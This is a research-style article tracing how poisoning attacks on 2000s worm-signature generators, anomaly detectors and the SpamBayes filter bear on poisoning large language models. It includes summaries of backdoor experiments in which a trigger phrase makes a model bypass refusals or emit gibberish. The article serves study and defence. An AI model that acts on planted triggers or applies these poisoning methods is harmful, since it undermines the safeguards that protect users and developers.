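# What the Poisoning of 2000s Intrusion Detectors Taught Later Work on Poisoning Large Models

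## Poisoning, detectors and the training of large models

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning system's training data, or adds to it, so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Security researchers worked out much of the subject between 2005 and 2012 by studying programs that monitor networks and email for signs of attack. The same problem now arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train them on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

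### How a detector learns from live traffic

An intrusion detection system inspects the traffic entering a network and raises an alarm or blocks the connection when it finds something hostile. In the early 2000s, many of these systems relied on signatures, byte patterns that occur in a known attack and ideally nowhere else. Security experts wrote the signatures by hand. When a new worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) appeared, they studied recordings of its traffic and published a pattern. *Polygraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, reports that this typically took hours or days. By then the worm could have reached a large share of the vulnerable machines.

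Signature generators extract byte patterns from suspicious network traffic and use them to block later attacks. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) describes an early one. The system first looks for outside machines that try to connect to several addresses where nothing answers, as a worm does when it looks for machines to infect. It treats such a machine as a scanner and stores whatever it sends over the next 24 hours in a pool of suspicious traffic. About every ten minutes, Autograph checks whether the pool is large enough. If it is, Autograph cuts the stored traffic into blocks, counts how many connections contain each block, and turns the most frequent blocks into signatures.

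Anyone can get traffic into that pool by scanning the network, and Autograph will then count the attacker's chosen bytes along with the worm's. Kim and Karp pointed out that an attacker could forge a source address to push a third party's traffic into the pool, and they proposed a handshake that only a genuine address can complete. The handshake does not stop an attacker who scans from a real address and then deliberately sends innocent-looking traffic. Kim and Karp expected such attacks once people knew that these systems were in use, and hoped that comparing candidate signatures across many sites would help. By 2006 other researchers had published attacks of this sort.

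An anomaly detector works the other way round: it learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm on departures from it. PAYL, the detector that Wang and Stolfo, in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, presented in 2004, is simple enough to write down. During training it records, for each service and each message length, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs on average and how much that frequency varies. It then scores a new message by its distance from the profile:

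d = Σ |xᵢ − ȳᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

Here xᵢ is the frequency of byte i in the new message, ȳᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency in the training traffic, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A distance above a set threshold triggers an alert.

An attacker can exploit this formula by sending messages full of unusual bytes while the detector is training. These messages pull the mean towards the attacker's values and, because they differ from the rest of the traffic, also widen the standard deviation. Both changes reduce the distance score of a later attack with the same bytes. Wang and Stolfo designed PAYL to keep learning after deployment and gradually discount old data, which keeps the profile current but also gives an attacker a new chance to poison it at every update.

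In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues explained that training only on clean traffic is impractical because most realistic collections of traffic already contain attacks and are too large to label by hand. They wrote that an attack in the training data "poisons" the normal model, and the detector can then miss that attack and its close relatives. This happens whether or not anyone meant to poison the data. They proposed a form of sanitization, which means finding and removing suspect examples before training.

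### How a language model learns, and from whom

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and different people can write into each.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text gathered mostly from the web. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 260 billion tokens, following a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Anyone who can publish or edit a page that ends up in the collection can add text to the training data, and Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2023 that attackers could do so in practice.

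In the next stage, instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on example requests and answers so that it follows instructions. The examples often include some in which the model refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues note that much of this data comes from outside contractors, and that an attacker might become one. They add that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied the feasibility of poisoning the web.

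In preference tuning, a developer uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better to train the model towards the answers they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators can add to this training data, and so can ordinary users where a developer collects ratings from the public. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that an attacker can plant hidden behaviour at this stage too.

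Fewer people can supply training data for a large model as training moves from the first stage to the last. Pretraining and the old detectors both use data from strangers, in amounts too large for anyone to read.

### The taxonomy of 2006

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) introduced the field's first widely used taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, which classified them along three axes.

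The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes a system's training through the training data, so all data poisoning is causative. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the trained system already makes. Padding a worm until its byte frequencies resemble normal traffic is an exploratory attack on PAYL, while sending odd traffic during PAYL's training is a causative one.

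The second axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack makes the system accept an intrusion as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the system becomes useless. An administrator may well switch off a detector that rejects legitimate web connections all day, which can be the attacker's goal.

The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker accepts any error of the desired kind. Barreno and colleagues treated it as a continuous scale.

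Four years later Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated each combination with an attack on a spam filter. The causative half looks like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Train the filter to let one particular spam message through | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Indiscriminate | Train the filter to let any one of several spam messages through | Train the filter to block ordinary mail in general |

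The 2006 paper gives an example of a detector attack that belongs in the top left cell. The detector draws a sphere of fixed size around the average of its training data and treats everything outside the sphere as abnormal. The attacker wants a particular intrusion that lies outside the sphere to count as normal. At each retraining, the attacker supplies points just inside the boundary, on the side facing the intrusion. These points shift the average, and the sphere with it, until the intrusion lies inside. Barreno and colleagues classed this as a causative targeted integrity attack.

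One of the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues fits the same cell fairly well. They added harmful questions to the instruction-tuning data, each ending in a chosen phrase and paired with a harmful answer. The resulting model still refused harmful questions without the phrase but complied with those that contained it. The attack is causative because it works through training data, and targeted because behaviour changes only on inputs with the phrase. It resembles an integrity attack in that a harmful request gets past a safeguard. The match is looser on specificity, because the attacker of the sphere wants one fixed intrusion accepted, whereas the attacker of the language model can attach the phrase to any harmful question and decide later which one to ask.

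### How the words have shifted

A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the changed behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a word, a longer string or some other pattern. Because the system behaves normally on all other inputs, ordinary testing can miss a backdoor. Researchers working on language models now use the terms "backdoor" and "targeted attack" where a writer of 2006 would have said "causative integrity attack".

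Part of the reason is that the systems produce different kinds of output. Integrity and availability, as Barreno and colleagues defined them, correspond to the two errors a yes-or-no classifier can make, false negatives and false positives. In 2010 they explicitly limited their analysis to such classifiers and left systems with more kinds of output for later. A language model produces open-ended text, so a false negative has no obvious meaning unless the model is deciding whether to refuse.

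Even the researchers who introduced the old terms changed their definitions slightly over time. In 2006, an availability attack involved both false positives and false negatives, but in 2010 it worked "usually via false positives". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which had several of the same authors, returned to both kinds of error and added a third violation, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from the learner.

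Current usage divides poisoning attacks mainly along what used to be the specificity axis. An availability attack is meant to make the whole system inaccurate or unusable, while a targeted attack is meant to change behaviour in any way on chosen inputs and leave the rest intact. Training a filter to block a single competitor's orders was therefore an availability attack in 2006 but would be a targeted attack today. The "denial-of-service" backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested can cause the same confusion. The poisoned model writes gibberish when it meets the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The 2006 taxonomy would class this as a targeted availability attack, but the model as a whole stays usable, so the results are not evidence of how much poison it takes to ruin a model for everybody.

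Other changes of terminology have caused less trouble. Correctly labelled poison consists of harmful training examples whose labels are true, such as a junk message that the defender rightly labels as spam but whose wording harms the filter trained on it. It matters when the defender labels data by hand and the attacker cannot choose the label. Researchers called it "delusive" in 2006 and have called it "clean-label" since 2018. Gradual poisoning, also called a boiling-frog attack, spreads the poison over several rounds of retraining so that no single round looks abnormal.

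The usual score also has a new name, attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended. Work on detectors tended to report the underlying error directly, such as the percentage of legitimate mail that a poisoned filter blocked.

### Rates and counts

Two quantities describe how much poison an attack uses. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training data, and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples.

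The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them hold 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of a training set of 12 billion tokens, the right size for a model of 600 million parameters. In the 260 billion tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model, the same 250 documents make up 0.00016%, a rate more than twenty times lower.

It therefore matters in practice whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Increasing the size of the training data makes their job harder only if they need a fixed share, because they must then place more documents. Souly and colleagues reported that their backdoors needed a roughly fixed number.

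The older literature mostly described poisoning in terms of rates, as did its best-known theorem. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that a learner cannot in general keep its error rate below ε if an attacker controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) or more of the training examples. For a tolerated error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8% of examples. The theorem concerns overall accuracy, though, and an attacker can get a single input misclassified while leaving the overall error rate almost unchanged.

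A poisoning rate also has to be reported with its unit. Huang and colleagues measured poison as a percentage of messages for a spam filter and as the volume of added traffic for a network detector. Neither figure converts directly into a share of documents or tokens. Those two shares also differ from each other, because a long document makes up a larger share of tokens than of documents.

### Four findings and the evidence for their descent

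Four findings from the work on detectors bear on language models:

1. Small amounts of poison can suffice.
2. The attacker's goal decides how much is needed.
3. Slow poisoning escapes checks. Barreno and colleagues had already warned in 2006 that gradual attacks on a continuously trained system might be hard to detect.
4. Cleaning the data often fails.

A finding was carried over if later authors cite the detector work for it and build on it, for instance by testing a defence against the attack that broke an earlier defence. It was dropped if it still applies to language models but later authors neither test nor discuss it. It was rediscovered if later authors reach the same result experimentally and present it as new, without citing the earlier work.

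Reference lists are the most direct evidence of influence, but they can mislead. Researchers may cite a paper in their introduction as a courtesy, even if it had no effect on their experiment. They may also leave out earlier work whose results reached them indirectly, through a survey or through work on image classifiers. Souly and colleagues, for example, credit the notion of a backdoor attack to a 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues, but that citation doesn't show what earlier work the 2017 paper drew on.

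Similar wording is weak evidence too. Two papers may both report that "very little" poison is enough, even though the amount is 1% of messages in one and a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions in the other. A later result repeats an earlier one only if the attackers had the same kind of goal and the experimenters measured the same quantity. Huang and colleagues plotted the success of their spam attacks against the percentage of poisoned messages while holding the size of the original training set fixed, so their curve cannot show whether success depended on the percentage or the number of poisoned messages.

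## 2005–2006: Worms that misled signature generators

Autograph's signatures are single blocks of bytes, so a polymorphic worm, which re-encrypts itself for every victim, can evade them. Newsome and colleagues built Polygraph in 2005 to catch such worms. By the end of 2006, three teams, including Newsome's, had published ways to mislead Polygraph or similar systems.

### How Polygraph builds a signature

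A polymorphic worm can scramble its own code but not everything it sends. To break into a server, it must send certain protocol keywords to steer the server's program down a particular path, and it usually has to overwrite a memory address with one of a few values that work. Newsome and colleagues surveyed more than fifteen known vulnerabilities and found that nearly all required the attacker to send some fixed bytes. In one attack on the Apache web server, the fixed parts were ordinary web keywords such as "GET" and "Host:" plus two bytes of an address. Most web requests contain the keywords, but very few innocent requests contain the whole set.

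Polygraph finds the fixed parts by comparing two pools of traffic. A separate program, the flow classifier, sorts each flow (the stream of bytes sent over one connection) into a suspicious pool or an innocuous pool. Polygraph then extracts tokens, which here are byte strings that appear in at least a set number of suspicious flows, not the tokens of a language model.

A conjunction signature is the set of tokens that every suspicious flow contains, and it matches a new flow only if the flow contains all of them. A token-subsequence signature also requires them to come in a fixed order. A Bayes signature is more lenient. It gives each token a score,

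λ = log [ P(token | suspicious) / P(token | innocuous) ]

and matches a new flow if the scores of the tokens in it add up to more than a threshold. Polygraph sets the threshold to catch as many suspicious flows as possible while keeping false alarms on the innocuous pool below a chosen rate.

When the suspicious pool contained only worm flows, three samples of the Apache worm were enough to produce a conjunction signature that caught every new copy of the worm and matched 0.0024% of innocent flows.

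Real flow classifiers make mistakes, though, and one innocuous flow in the suspicious pool ruins a simple conjunction, because the worm's address bytes no longer occur in every flow. Polygraph therefore sorts the suspicious flows into clusters. It starts with one flow per cluster, computes the signature that each pair of clusters would share, and merges the pair whose signature matches the fewest innocuous flows. It repeats this until any further merger would cause too many false alarms, then issues a signature for each cluster of at least three flows. The procedure is greedy: it takes the best merger at each step and never undoes one. Newsome and colleagues knew that an early coincidence could spoil the result, but an exhaustive search would have taken too much computation.

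To test the system, they mixed five worm flows with a growing number of ordinary requests drawn at random from recorded traffic. The Bayes signatures kept working until this noise exceeded 80% of the suspicious flows. The limit was 80% because Polygraph used a token in a Bayes signature only if at least 20% of suspicious flows contained it. The conjunction signatures, with clustering, still caught every worm at 91% noise.

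### Deliberate noise

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, considered a worm that supplies its own noise. The worm sends a fake flow to the same machine alongside each copy of itself. The fake has the same protocol keywords and nearly the same byte frequencies as the real flow but lacks the fixed bytes that make the attack work. A classifier that detects scanning or traffic to decoy machines will put both flows in the suspicious pool, so one fake per worm flow produces 50% noise.

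Each fake also has a few random strings in common with the worm copy it accompanies, and with no other flow. These strings exploit the clustering rule. Take two worm flows, w₁ and w₂, and their fakes, f₁ and f₂:

1. Merging w₁ with w₂ would give a useful signature that contains the worm's fixed bytes. A little innocent traffic contains those bytes too. In the web traffic that Perdisci and colleagues recorded, 7 of 100,459 innocuous flows did.
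2. Merging w₁ with f₁ gives a signature that contains their random strings. If an innocent flow contains each byte with probability q, it contains m such bytes with probability q^m. With enough random bytes, the expected number of false alarms is practically zero.
3. Polygraph prefers the signature with fewer false alarms, so it merges w₁ with f₁ and later w₂ with f₂.
4. The two pairs have only protocol keywords in common. A signature made of those would block ordinary traffic, so Polygraph stops merging.

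No cluster now holds two copies of the worm, and no signature contains the bytes that the worm can't change.

Bayes signatures involve no clustering, so the fake flows also include content meant to distort the scores. Perdisci and colleagues picked strings that occur in roughly 5% to 20% of normal web requests, such as the name of a browser version, and cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece becomes a token with a modest score. A normal request that contains the whole string contains every piece, so its total score can exceed the worm's. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of innocuous flows, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

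Polygraph's software was not public, so the team rebuilt it from the published description. They put five worm copies in the suspicious pool and repeated the attack 45 times with one pair of browser strings and 20 times with another. The table shows the share of runs in which Polygraph failed to produce a useful signature, with the 45-run figure first.

| Signature type | One fake per worm (50% noise) | Two fakes per worm (67% noise) |
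|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% / 65% | 88.9% / 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60% / 40% | 73.3% / 90% |
| Bayes | 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% / 20% | 62.2% / 85% |

The last row matters most, because a defender needs only one signature that works. At 50% noise, Polygraph still produced a working signature in more than half of the runs, so the attack made it unreliable rather than useless. The attacker needed two fakes per worm to defeat all three signature types in most runs.

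Polygraph's tolerance of random noise in the 2005 test did not show that it could tolerate noise chosen by an attacker. The random requests in that test resembled the worm only by accident, whereas the attackers designed each fake around the rule Polygraph uses to merge clusters. The 80% figure therefore applied only to random noise, and an attacker could need less.

### Misleading a learner with correct labels

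Defenders can counter fake flows by keeping them out of the pool. By 2006, researchers had tools that ran a server under close observation and detected whether a flow took control of it. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) accepted that such a check would defeat noise injection but showed that learning could still fail. Their "delusive" adversary sends only genuine worm flows, all of which the defender labels correctly, but the worm carries extra material that misleads the learner.

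In a red-herring attack, this material consists of spurious features, byte strings that do nothing for the worm but end up in the signature. The attacker then leaves them out, and the signature no longer matches. In the randomized version, the worm has α possible spurious features and includes each with probability p in every copy. Suppose a conjunction learner has seen s copies:

- A given feature occurs in all s copies with probability p^s, so on average α p^s features enter the signature.
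- A new copy matches only if it contains all of those features, which happens with probability p^(α p^s).
- The false-negative rate, the share of new copies that escape, is therefore F = 1 − p^(α p^s).

Take α = 400, s = 200 and p = e^(−1/200), or about 0.995. Then p^s is e^(−1), or 0.368, and about 147 spurious features enter the signature. A new copy contains all 147 with probability e^(−147/200), or 0.48, so about 52% of new copies get through after the learner has studied 200 correctly labelled samples. (The formula treats the average number of features as if it were the actual number. Averaging over the possible numbers changes this result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.)

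A higher p puts more features into the signature but also makes a new copy more likely to contain them. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives the best value for the attacker, p = e^(−1/s), which is the value used above. F then becomes 1 − e^(−α/(e·s)), which depends only on the ratio of features to samples. To keep the same escape rate against twice as many samples, the attacker needs twice as many features. The attacker also has to fix p in advance. At p = 0.995, the formula gives an escape rate of 85% after 10 samples but 15% after 500.

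Newsome and colleagues tested the formula with a real exploit for a small web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, enough for 400 two-byte features. They trained Polygraph's conjunction learner on worms that used this exploit, generated 1,000 new copies for each measurement, and found error rates that matched the formula's prediction.

The dropped version of the attack is cruder and stronger. Every copy of the worm carries all α features until a signature appears, and new copies then leave one out. The signature misses them all until the defender captures one and issues an update. The worm then drops another feature, and it can repeat this until it has dropped all α. Unlike in the randomized version, the attacker has to find out when each update goes live.

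To estimate the damage, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that tries internet addresses at random. In their model, a million machines are vulnerable, and the defender monitors 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses. Between one hit on a monitored address and the next, an unblocked worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable machines. The model assumes Polygraph needs five samples of an ordinary polymorphic worm, which therefore infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. The dropped red herring with 400 features raises the number of samples needed to 400, so the worm infects 1 − 0.999^400, or 33%, of the vulnerable machines. The randomized version, with p = 0.999, infects 30.5%.

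Several of the model's assumptions favour the defender. The system recognises every worm flow that reaches a monitored address, and each new signature protects all machines instantly. The worm also wastes attempts on random addresses and on machines it has already infected. With realistic delays, the dropped red herring would do more harm, because each of its 400 steps would give the worm more time to spread unblocked. Other assumptions favour the worm, since machines are never patched and conjunction signatures are the only defence.

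Clustering the worm flows doesn't help Polygraph. If it puts them all in one cluster, the signature is the same as before. If it splits them up, the flows in each cluster share more spurious features, and the signatures become even narrower. Hamsa, a rival generator from 2006, did better because it stopped adding tokens once false alarms were low enough. With 400 features, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%.

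Polygraph's Bayes signatures also resist red herrings, as the 2005 paper had predicted. Their threshold depends on innocuous traffic, so extra features only raise the worm's score. Against these signatures, Newsome and colleagues used an inseparability attack, which makes it impossible to tell worm flows from some legitimate flows by score. They chose spurious features that tend to occur together in a small share of legitimate requests.

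Suppose ten such features each occur in 5% of legitimate requests, always together, and each copy of the worm carries a random three of them. Each feature then occurs in 30% of worm flows, six times its rate in legitimate ones. Multiplying these ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the three features contribute a factor of 6³, or 216, to a worm flow's score, while a legitimate request containing all ten features scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If the worm's fixed bytes occur in one legitimate flow in 14,000, roughly as in the traffic that Perdisci and colleagues recorded, they contribute a further factor of 14,000. That raises the worm's score to about 3 million, a twentieth of the legitimate request's.

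Any threshold that catches this worm also blocks those requests. More samples don't change that, so the learner never recovers, unlike in the red-herring attacks, where it eventually does.

Correct labels do not make training data safe. A label records only whether a flow was a worm, so the learner has to infer which bytes made it one from examples whose other contents the attacker chose. A defender who checks the examples one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. Later work on clean-label attacks also deals with correctly labeled examples that mislead the learner.

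### Making the generator block legitimate traffic

An attacker may also want to cause a signature to be generated. In an allergy attack, the attacker makes the signature generator learn a pattern from legitimate traffic, so that the network's own defences block that traffic. Chung and Mok (2006) demonstrated this on Autograph in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. The paper appeared with *Paragraph* in the conference volume *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (2006), edited by Zamboni and Kruegel.

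The attacker's machines scan the network to get their traffic into Autograph's suspicious pool, then repeatedly send the web request the attacker wants blocked. Autograph can keep a blacklist of blocks seen in normal traffic and refuse to make signatures from them. It uses a flow's content to decide where to divide it into blocks, so a complete request always yields the same blocks. The attacker can get around the blacklist by sending random fragments of the request, because a fragment can yield a block that straddles two blacklisted blocks and matches neither.

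Chung and Mok tried this on requests for three pages of their university's website, after blacklisting every block of those requests and of five related ones. Two machines each sent 30 fragments 50 times, for a total of 3,000 flows per round. A single signature is enough to block a page, and with fragments of 80 to 160 bytes, one round was very likely to succeed at all reasonable settings of Autograph.

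The test was easier than a live attack. Autograph processed only traffic recorded from the two attacking machines, so the attacker's blocks did not have to compete with those from other scanners. Chung and Mok argued that 20 machines sending more copies would overcome such competition. The signatures mostly affected Internet Explorer, whose requests the attackers had copied, and an attacker would have to repeat the procedure for each popular browser.

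Chung and Mok compared their attack to the availability attacks in the taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues. The attacker needs only traffic that the generator counts, not a worm or a vulnerability.

### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Each of these attacks exploited the rules of a particular system, so a better-designed learner might have escaped them all. But Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that better design can help only up to a limit.

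In their model, the learner receives one flow at a time, predicts whether it is malicious, is then told the correct answer and updates itself. The true signature is a conjunction of n tokens. For each token, the attacker can construct a reflecting set of r tokens that includes the true one, and the learner can't tell from its data which one is true. That leaves r^n possible signatures.

The attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. It does this by presenting a flow that contains every candidate token except half of one reflecting set. The flow is malicious only if the true token is in the half that remains. Whatever the learner predicts, the opposite label is still consistent with everything it has seen and eliminates only half of the set. The attacker can repeat this log₂ r times for each of the n tokens. A learner that makes random choices can be forced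 to make at least half as many mistakes on average. Both bounds hold even when every label is correct.

They become much worse for a learner that may make only one kind of error, as Venkataraman and colleagues showed. Take ten true tokens with reflecting sets of 1,000:

| What the learner may do | Forced mistakes | With n = 10, r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Make either kind of error | n log₂ r | about 100 |
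| Never block innocent traffic | n(r − 1) | 9,990 missed attacks |
| Never miss an attack | r^n − 1 | about 10³⁰ false alarms |

The middle row generalizes the dropped red herring. Each of the n reflecting sets contains r − 1 spurious tokens, for a total of n(r − 1), and the learner misses one attack for each spurious token it eliminates. Administrators who refuse to block legitimate traffic push their systems towards this row. The last two rows differ because a malicious flow gives the learner more information than an innocent one. A malicious flow must contain every true token, so the learner can rule out any token missing from it, whereas an innocent flow shows only that at least one true token is missing.

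These bounds are finite, and a learning algorithm called Winnow comes close to the first, making at most n(log r + log n) mistakes. The learner converges in this model because the true signature stays fixed and it gains information from each mistake. It may still converge too late, depending on how far a worm spreads in the meantime.

The bounds also weaken when an attack has little in common with normal traffic. If at most half of the true tokens ever occur together in normal traffic, the lower bound for a common class of learners falls to log₂ r, or about 10 mistakes in the example. These learners compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Venkataraman and colleagues concluded that pattern extraction might still work against such attacks if few or no samples are mislabeled.

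### Which replies stop which attacks

| Reply | Attacks it stops | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether each suspicious flow really exploits the host | Deliberate noise; allergy attacks made of harmless requests | Red herrings; inseparability attacks |
| Identify which parts of a flow cause the exploit | Most attacks that rely on spurious features | Those that mislead the analysis itself |
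| Set a Bayes threshold on innocuous traffic | Red herrings | Inseparability attacks; deliberate noise |
| Train on innocuous traffic recorded weeks earlier | Late planting of the worm's own bytes in the innocuous pool | Early planting of spurious features |
| Compare new signatures with normal traffic | Accidental false alarms; simple allergy attacks | More advanced allergy attacks |

Checking flows against a real host is the strongest reply to mislabelled poison, but Newsome and colleagues noted that the monitoring slows a server significantly, so a defender can use it only on a sample of traffic. Perdisci and colleagues objected that the available tools covered worms that attack applications but were not effective against those that attack the operating system. An attacker can also still get legitimate traffic blocked despite the check. In an inseparability attack, the attacker chooses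 which legitimate features a genuine worm carries, and this determines what kind of request the signature will block.

Perdisci and colleagues considered two simpler repairs for Bayes signatures. A defender could discard flows that contain pieces of common browser strings. But the team had found about 300 candidate strings in only 5,000 flows, and the worm can switch between them. A filter broad enough to catch them all might also remove real worm tokens. Alternatively, the matcher could count each byte of a flow towards only one token, so that overlapping pieces no longer add up. An attacker could respond by cutting several strings into pieces that don't overlap, though this would probably cause fewer false alarms.

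Polygraph used old traffic for its innocuous pool to defend against an attacker who plants a worm's fixed bytes there so that the correct signature seems to match innocuous traffic. The attacker can't plant those bytes before knowing which vulnerability the worm will use. Newsome and colleagues realised a year later that spurious features don't depend on the vulnerability, so an attacker can invent some, send them in harmless traffic for months, and then include them in the worm.

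An obvious defense against allergy attacks is to compare signatures with a stored collection of normal traffic, but Chung and Mok argued that the collection takes too much memory, that the comparison takes too much time, and that existing filters targeted accidental false alarms. They later presented two more advanced allergy attacks that such a collection can't stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Having a person approve each signature would restore the delay that automatic generation was meant to remove.

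Newsome and colleagues were most hopeful about identifying the parts of a flow that cause the exploit. A monitor that follows a server as an attack takes control of it can identify which bytes matter and discard features that have no effect, however often they occur. It can also describe conditions that a set of tokens can't, such as the minimum length a field needs to overflow a buffer. But the defender has to run the vulnerable software at every monitoring point, whereas Polygraph needed only a connection to the network.

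## 2006–2012: Small shares and slow drift in filters and anomaly detectors

By 2008, people had downloaded the open-source spam filter SpamBayes more than 700,000 times. That year, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) showed that an attacker who supplied 1% of the filter's training messages could make it useless.

They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and that every attack message would enter the training data labelled as spam. That label was correct, as were the labels on the red herrings that misled Polygraph. An organisation that retrained its filter every week on all incoming mail would train on such messages without anyone making a mistake.

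### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes learns from mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. For each word w it computes a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. SpamBayes moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. It scores a new message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure". Users who must search an "unsure" folder for real mail gain little from the filter, so Nelson and colleagues also counted legitimate mail marked "unsure" as damage.

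In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain a whole dictionary. Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and a certain surname occurs in 20 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its spam score is 0. After the filter learns 101 attack messages as spam, about 2% of the spam contains the surname, compared with 0.4% of the legitimate mail, and the score rises to 0.83. The score of a common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate and 500 spam messages rises only from 0.20 to 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly through less common words, such as names and jargon, which previously helped the filter recognise real mail.

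The formula also shows that, apart from the adjustment for rare words, this attacker needs a fixed share of the mail rather than a fixed number of messages. The published curves don't settle this. The score depends on s and h, which are both shares, so if the mailbox doubles in size and the attacker sends the same 101 messages, s halves. The attacker would need to send twice as many messages to have the same effect.

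### Blocking all mail and blocking one message

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, using training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version used a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage, but Barreno and colleagues judged in 2010 that even the 10% false-positive rate it caused would make a filter unusable.

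The attack is much larger when measured in words. At 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 101 messages, the poison was therefore 1% of the messages but about three-quarters of the words. SpamBayes counts only whether a word occurs in a message, so the attacker can add words without sending more messages, up to the length the mail system allows.

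In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guesses some of the words it will contain. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random and attacked each in a mailbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the mailbox, but they are 6%.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified 32% of the targets.

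Blocking one email took at least as many attack messages as ruining the whole filter. The focused attacker needed to control 2% of the training messages for a one-in-three chance of blocking a single email, while the dictionary attacker needed only 1% to make the filter lose a third of all legitimate mail. The focused attack did use fewer words, and it was harder to detect. A test that discards training messages that harm the filter's accuracy caught every dictionary message but could not tell focused messages from ordinary spam.

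The two attacks differ only in how much the attacker knows. In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and a message's total score never falls when one of its words becomes more spam-like. Adding more words therefore never weakens the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word in the language, while one who knows the target message can have the same effect on it using only the words it contains.

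Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the two thresholds after each training round, reasoning that the attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. The filter then stopped marking legitimate messages as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mailbox.

Nelson and colleagues cite the earlier attacks on the signature generators Polygraph and Autograph and say their own use similar ideas. They also point out that Newsome's team had not tested its attack on Bayes signatures against a real system.

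### The limit for any learner

A better filter would have lost less mail, but poisoning can do some damage to any learner. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied an adversary who controls each training example with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state.

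Their limit on β follows from a technique they call the method of induced distributions. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Two possible rules agree on all messages except one kind, which makes up a share ε of the mail. Under rule A these messages are spam, and under rule B they are legitimate.
2. Rule A is true. The attacker spends every poisoned example on a message of the disputed kind, labelled legitimate.
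3. The learner sees such messages labelled spam in a share (1 − β)ε of its examples and labelled legitimate in a share β.
4. If the two shares are equal, the data look exactly as they would if rule B were true and the attacker were pushing the other way. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of ε.

Setting β = (1 − β)ε gives β = ε/(1 + ε). A learner that must keep its error rate below 1% can therefore fail once an attacker controls 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%, of the examples. Conversely, an attacker who controls a share β of the examples can force an error rate of β/(1 − β), which is 1.01% when β is 1%.

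SpamBayes did far worse than that. It lost 36% of legitimate mail, which in a mailbox that is half spam means an error on about 18% of all messages. Nelson's attacker was also weaker than the one in the theorem, because it could not choose labels. Most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes scores words. The theorem gives the least harm that a capable attacker can guarantee against any learner, so it is a poor guide to how much harm an attack will do to a particular system.

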